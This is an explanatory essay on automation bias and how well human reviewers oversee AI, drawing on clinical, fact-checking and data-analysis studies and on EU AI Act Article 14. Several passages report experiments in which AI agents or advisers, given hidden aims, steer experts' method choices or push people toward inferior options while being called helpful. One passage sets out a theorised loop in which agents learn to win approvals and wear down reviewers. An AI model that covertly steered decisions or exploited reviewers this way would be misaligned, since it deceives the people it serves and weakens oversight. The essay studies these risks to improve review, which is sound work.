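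Schlicker and colleagues expected judging first to help the doctors too. But on the last ten recordings, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw the AI's answer first. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to +27 points for this gap, so judging first may not have done harm, but if it helped on those recordings, it probably helped very little.

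The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they made different comparisons. Buçinca and colleagues compared forcing with explanations, and explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong advice. In the other study, the doctors in the comparison group saw only "normal" or "abnormal", with no explanation.

Participants seem to have treated disagreement with the AI as evidence that they were wrong, which may help explain why they deferred to it. Among those who judged before seeing the AI's answer, confidence in their own unaided answers fell as the AI got worse, although their accuracy didn't. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

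Given what they had read, this was reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) = 0.86.

A doctor who believes the 96% figure should therefore usually defer, even after listening carefully. The mistake was to keep believing the figure, and the procedure described in the study did not include showing participants the right answer. Li and Steyvers's participants did see the right answers, and they learned to correct for an AI that misstated its confidence.

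The rate of disagreement could have revealed the malfunction. The same doctor should disagree with a 96%-accurate AI on about 22% of recordings. At the AI's real accuracy in the four blocks, the expected rates are 26%, 44%, 50% and 80%. One doctor might blame a few extra disagreements on difficult recordings, but a computer that compared many doctors' first answers with the AI's could raise an alarm fairly early. Judging first may be useful even if it doesn't improve the doctor's final decision, because it gives the hospital an independent record to check the AI against. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better able than a busy physician to detect such failures.

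### When both options are defensible

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) studied choices that, unlike the doctors' task, have no right answers. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, worked on a realistic assignment with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether to expand or end an advisory programme for its members.

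Along the way, the analysts had to make four choices about method, each with two reasonable options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- measure yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost;
- compare farms by adjusting for their differences, or compare how their results changed over time;
- assess all the cooperative's farms or only those in the programme;
- count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more.

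For each choice, a coin flip secretly decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the study, reports that the agent's instructions also told it not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Each analyst made four choices, and they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even analysts who had already taken a side often changed it, and they were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent's option differed from theirs than when it matched.

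An analyst who follows the agent hasn't made a mistake if both options are defensible. The analyst may have been persuaded by a good argument or may not have minded which option to use. The experiment doesn't show whether the same people would have accepted a method that was plainly wrong. It also compared agents with opposite opinions, so it can't show whether a well-prepared human colleague would have been just as influential.

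Working with the agent may even have made the analyses sounder. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it.

The result matters for oversight because a sign-off is supposed to provide a second opinion, and it provides little of one if the agent's preference largely determines the analyst's choice. The agent's preference on the final recommendation had no statistically significant effect by itself, but in an exploratory analysis its preferences on method alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent could therefore influence a conclusion through small choices that would each pass review. If many teams use the same model, they may also agree with one another just because of its defaults.

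A supervisor who read only the analysts' written justifications would have seen little sign of this influence. When justifying their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent. This doesn't prove that the others were unaware of its influence, since people defending a method usually give reasons for it without saying who suggested it.

The study had only 50 participants, and according to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 had started. Even so, the effect on the choices of method is so large that it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

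Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave some AI advisers a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. The 233 participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. The misleading advisers raised preference for the inferior option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 79% to 87% of the participants who used these advisers still called them helpful. However, the participants were not reviewing work in their own profession, and the advisers were set up to mislead them.

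Expertise seems to reduce the problem but not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, while the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 82% to 46%. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals did the same data-science test with an agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, while experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output. The study didn't assign how much each person delegated, so weaker analysts may have delegated more because they found the test harder.

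### What should a reviewer see?

The main finding of *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) is that a reviewer may do better with the AI's evidence than with its verdict. The paper is a Google DeepMind study of amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people check the work of other AIs. This approach is meant to keep human checks useful when AI systems produce work that people find difficult to judge alone.

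People and an AI fact-checker that searched the web judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual people 75.1%, and a majority vote of several people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised accuracy to 89.3%.

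The researchers then tested whether the AI could still help people with those 280 sentences. One group had no help, and nine others each saw a different display. The table shows how some of these displays changed accuracy compared with no help.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
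| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3%, up from 71.3%) | No clear change (64.0%, compared with 61.5%) |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Of the nine displays tested, only the one with search results and quotations significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. The published accuracy without help is 69.3%, but the table's breakdown implies about 67%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The gain could also be due to chance. If the tests were independent and no display had any effect, at least one of the nine would still produce a result this strong about a fifth of the time.

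The pattern still makes sense, because people can check a quotation against the sentence, whereas a verdict with a well-written argument saves them the effort of checking. That helps when the verdict is right but does harm when it is wrong.

In a later round, people who saw the search results and quotations raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. But the researchers compared this with the 89.3% from the first round, and many of the later participants had probably practised in the meantime. People clearly improved with practice, since those without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences by the final round, up from 75.1% in the first. By then, seeing the quotations no longer made a detectable difference to people's accuracy, and seeing the full display with verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate.

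A larger study found a similar problem with help that includes suggested answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* had 416 people answer 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in AI oversight, such as whether a model was lying or whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Some saw three candidate answers from an AI, each with a short reason. Others worked with an AI that split the question into parts and filled in the parts where its confidence was high. The table shows the percentage accuracy of groups of three people.

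| Help | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong, without help | Questions the AI got wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers | 61.7 | 36.7 | 20.6 |
| Question split into parts | 64.5 | 36.2 | 21.8 |

Without help, the groups were right on 62.5% of all questions, so overall accuracy hardly changed. But with help, they corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Offering alternative answers didn't prevent this. On one set of questions about deception, when the AI's top answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. The way the study assigned people to conditions means it can't prove that the help caused the difference, but the pattern resembles the one in the DeepMind experiment.

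### Does knowing about automation bias reduce it?

The EU AI Act relies partly on overseers' awareness of automation bias. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Overseers must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. They must also be able to interpret the output and to override or disregard it. The article doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch.

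None of the experiments described here compared people who had learned about automation bias with people who hadn't, so they don't show whether awareness reduces it. The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. Jain and colleagues warned participants in several places that the AI's summary and evidence could mislead them and that its verdict could be wrong, but people still relied too much on the fuller displays. The warnings may have helped somewhat, but everyone who used the AI saw them, so the study can't measure their effect.

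People may also recognise a bias in general without noticing it in themselves. An essay in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers changed the listed prices of houses. The listed prices influenced experienced estate agents' valuations as strongly as students', but the agents largely denied being influenced, while the students admitted it.

Learning that a particular AI is wrong seems more useful than a general warning. In the study by Jones and colleagues, feedback after each question made people much better at resisting a model that was always wrong. A company that wants to fulfill the purpose of Article 14 could therefore show reviewers examples of its system's errors and then measure whether they catch new ones.

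### Does reviewing wear out the reviewer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them.

1. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can follow, and keeps asking for permission to continue.
2. People get tired of these requests and approve them with less thought.
3. Because the agent does more of the work, people lose track of what it is doing and get less practice at doing the work themselves.
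4. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and train the next agent to win more of them.
5. The new agent writes confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely.

The first two steps match a common experience of clicking through permission requests, although much of the evidence comes from users' own accounts. The third depends partly on loss of skill, on which the colonoscopy studies have produced conflicting results. Mitchell and colleagues present the last two as a possible feedback loop, but no experiment has yet followed it from start to finish.

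They also answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The DeepMind results give each side some support. People got much better at checking facts with practice, but the AI's verdicts still influenced them.

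Mitchell and colleagues say that better explanations and logs are necessary but not enough, because explanations can increase misplaced trust and no display can fix an exhausting work schedule. The difference between quotations and verdicts in the DeepMind study suggests that the choice of tool matters a great deal, at least for people new to the task.

A third objection is that well-aligned AI won't need human overseers. Mitchell and colleagues reply that developers often align AI by training it on human ratings. If tired people give high ratings to fluent but wrong answers, the training will reward those answers.

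### The case for keeping human review

The best reason to keep people involved is that they still get some questions right that the AI gets wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, people working without help were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. The AI alone scored 65.3%, so a perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would have scored 78.0%. No such rule exists yet, and across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, even the best rule for each combination did slightly worse on average than using the better of the two sources.

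Experts can also be harder to mislead than other people. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool for skin conditions. The AI's explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians did not show this pattern.

According to Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue in the medical journal JAMA that when an AI is consistently better than people, adding a person to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. One of the co-authors is the technology investor Vinod Khosla.

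A simple formula shows when each side is right. Let e be the share of cases that the AI gets wrong, q the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and r the share of the AI's right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. Review changes accuracy by

e × q − (1 − e) × r.

On the first ten heart sounds, the AI was right 90% of the time and the people reviewing its answers were right 81% of the time. The reviewers must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how many of its errors they caught. Even a reviewer who caught every error would have been less accurate than the AI alone if they rejected more than 11% of its correct answers. If an AI is wrong on 1% of cases and the reviewer catches half of its errors, that limit falls to about 0.5%. This supports Emanuel and colleagues' argument for very reliable AIs, and it fits the estimate that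 people would add little to the newest models' accuracy in fact-checking.

But the formula weights all errors equally, which is usually wrong for a safeguard. Suppose an agent asks for permission before each action, and one action in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer stops half of the harmful actions but also blocks 5% of the harmless ones. In 2,000 actions, the reviewer prevents one harmful action and causes about 100 needless interruptions. That is worthwhile if the harmful action would have deleted a customer database and each interruption takes a minute, but not if it would only have formatted a file badly.

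The formula also assumes that the AI's error rate is known and stable, but the main reason for a safeguard is that it might not be. When the heart-sound AI failed completely, the only right answers came from its reviewers, even though most of them hadn't noticed the failure.

### Designing and testing the review

An organisation that relies on a reviewer should test that person on the screen they will actually use, with some wrong AI answers included. The heart-sound reviewers would have performed steadily throughout on a test without the AI, even as their decisions with it got much worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards: the person and the AI together should beat the AI alone, or they should at least do no worse than the person alone. Their participants failed the first standard when the AI was reliable and the second when it wasn't, so an organisation should choose its standard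 before it sees the results.

The test should also cover working conditions, because an analyst who can detect a bad payment in five minutes is little use as a safeguard if the job allows only 20 seconds. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" to describe arrangements where a reviewer is present but can't exercise independent judgement. It recommends checking whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence and authority, and whether the organisation protects them when they object.

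Designers should choose deliberately whether reviewers see the AI's answer. For people who are new to a task, the DeepMind results support showing sources they can check and leaving out the verdict. Where a mistake would be very serious, a second person could judge the case without seeing the AI's answer, and the organisation could investigate any disagreement. For choices without a right answer, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest, according to 凤凰网, that the agent present the best case for both sides or ask for the user's view first. The heart-sound study and the 53-point effect on analysts who had already taken a side are both reasons to test asking for the user's view first before relying on it.

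A single accuracy figure can hide the errors that a safeguard is meant to catch. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, people working without help recognised 89.7% of unsafe agent plans. With the three candidate answers they recognised 81.2%, so they missed nearly twice as many, although they got better at recognising safe plans. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* shows why it also helps to count answers that change. With help from a language model, junior physicians cut their most common error in classifying deposits in the neck arteries from 88 cases to 21. Yet 33 of their 800 readings were right without the AI and wrong with it, and a hospital that looked only at the improvement wouldn't know which patients these new errors put at risk.

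Once the system is in use, an organisation can insert cases with known answers, including deliberate AI errors, to see whether reviewers catch the errors. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and suggest giving reviewers a break or more training if they miss too many. The system has to remove each planted error afterwards, whatever the reviewer decides.

Planted errors might also improve the review itself. When an AI makes few errors, reviewers are more likely to miss them, and known targets helped with this problem in the visual-search study by Becker and colleagues. But the known targets worked partly by drawing people's eyes to similar items. If every planted error is a wrong date, reviewers may get better at catching wrong dates but not other mistakes. Planted errors should therefore vary and resemble the mistakes the AI really makes.

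A few planted cases can't prove that a reviewer is reliable. Someone who catches all of n planted errors could still have a true miss rate as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95% confidence level. For 20 errors this is 14%, and for 100 it is 3%. The figure applies only to errors like the planted ones. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff instead of fixing the review process.

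Organisations need to repeat these tests when the model, the wording on the screen or the reviewers' experience changes. In the DeepMind study, the same full display made no significant difference to overall accuracy in one round but made people less accurate in a later one, after they had practised.
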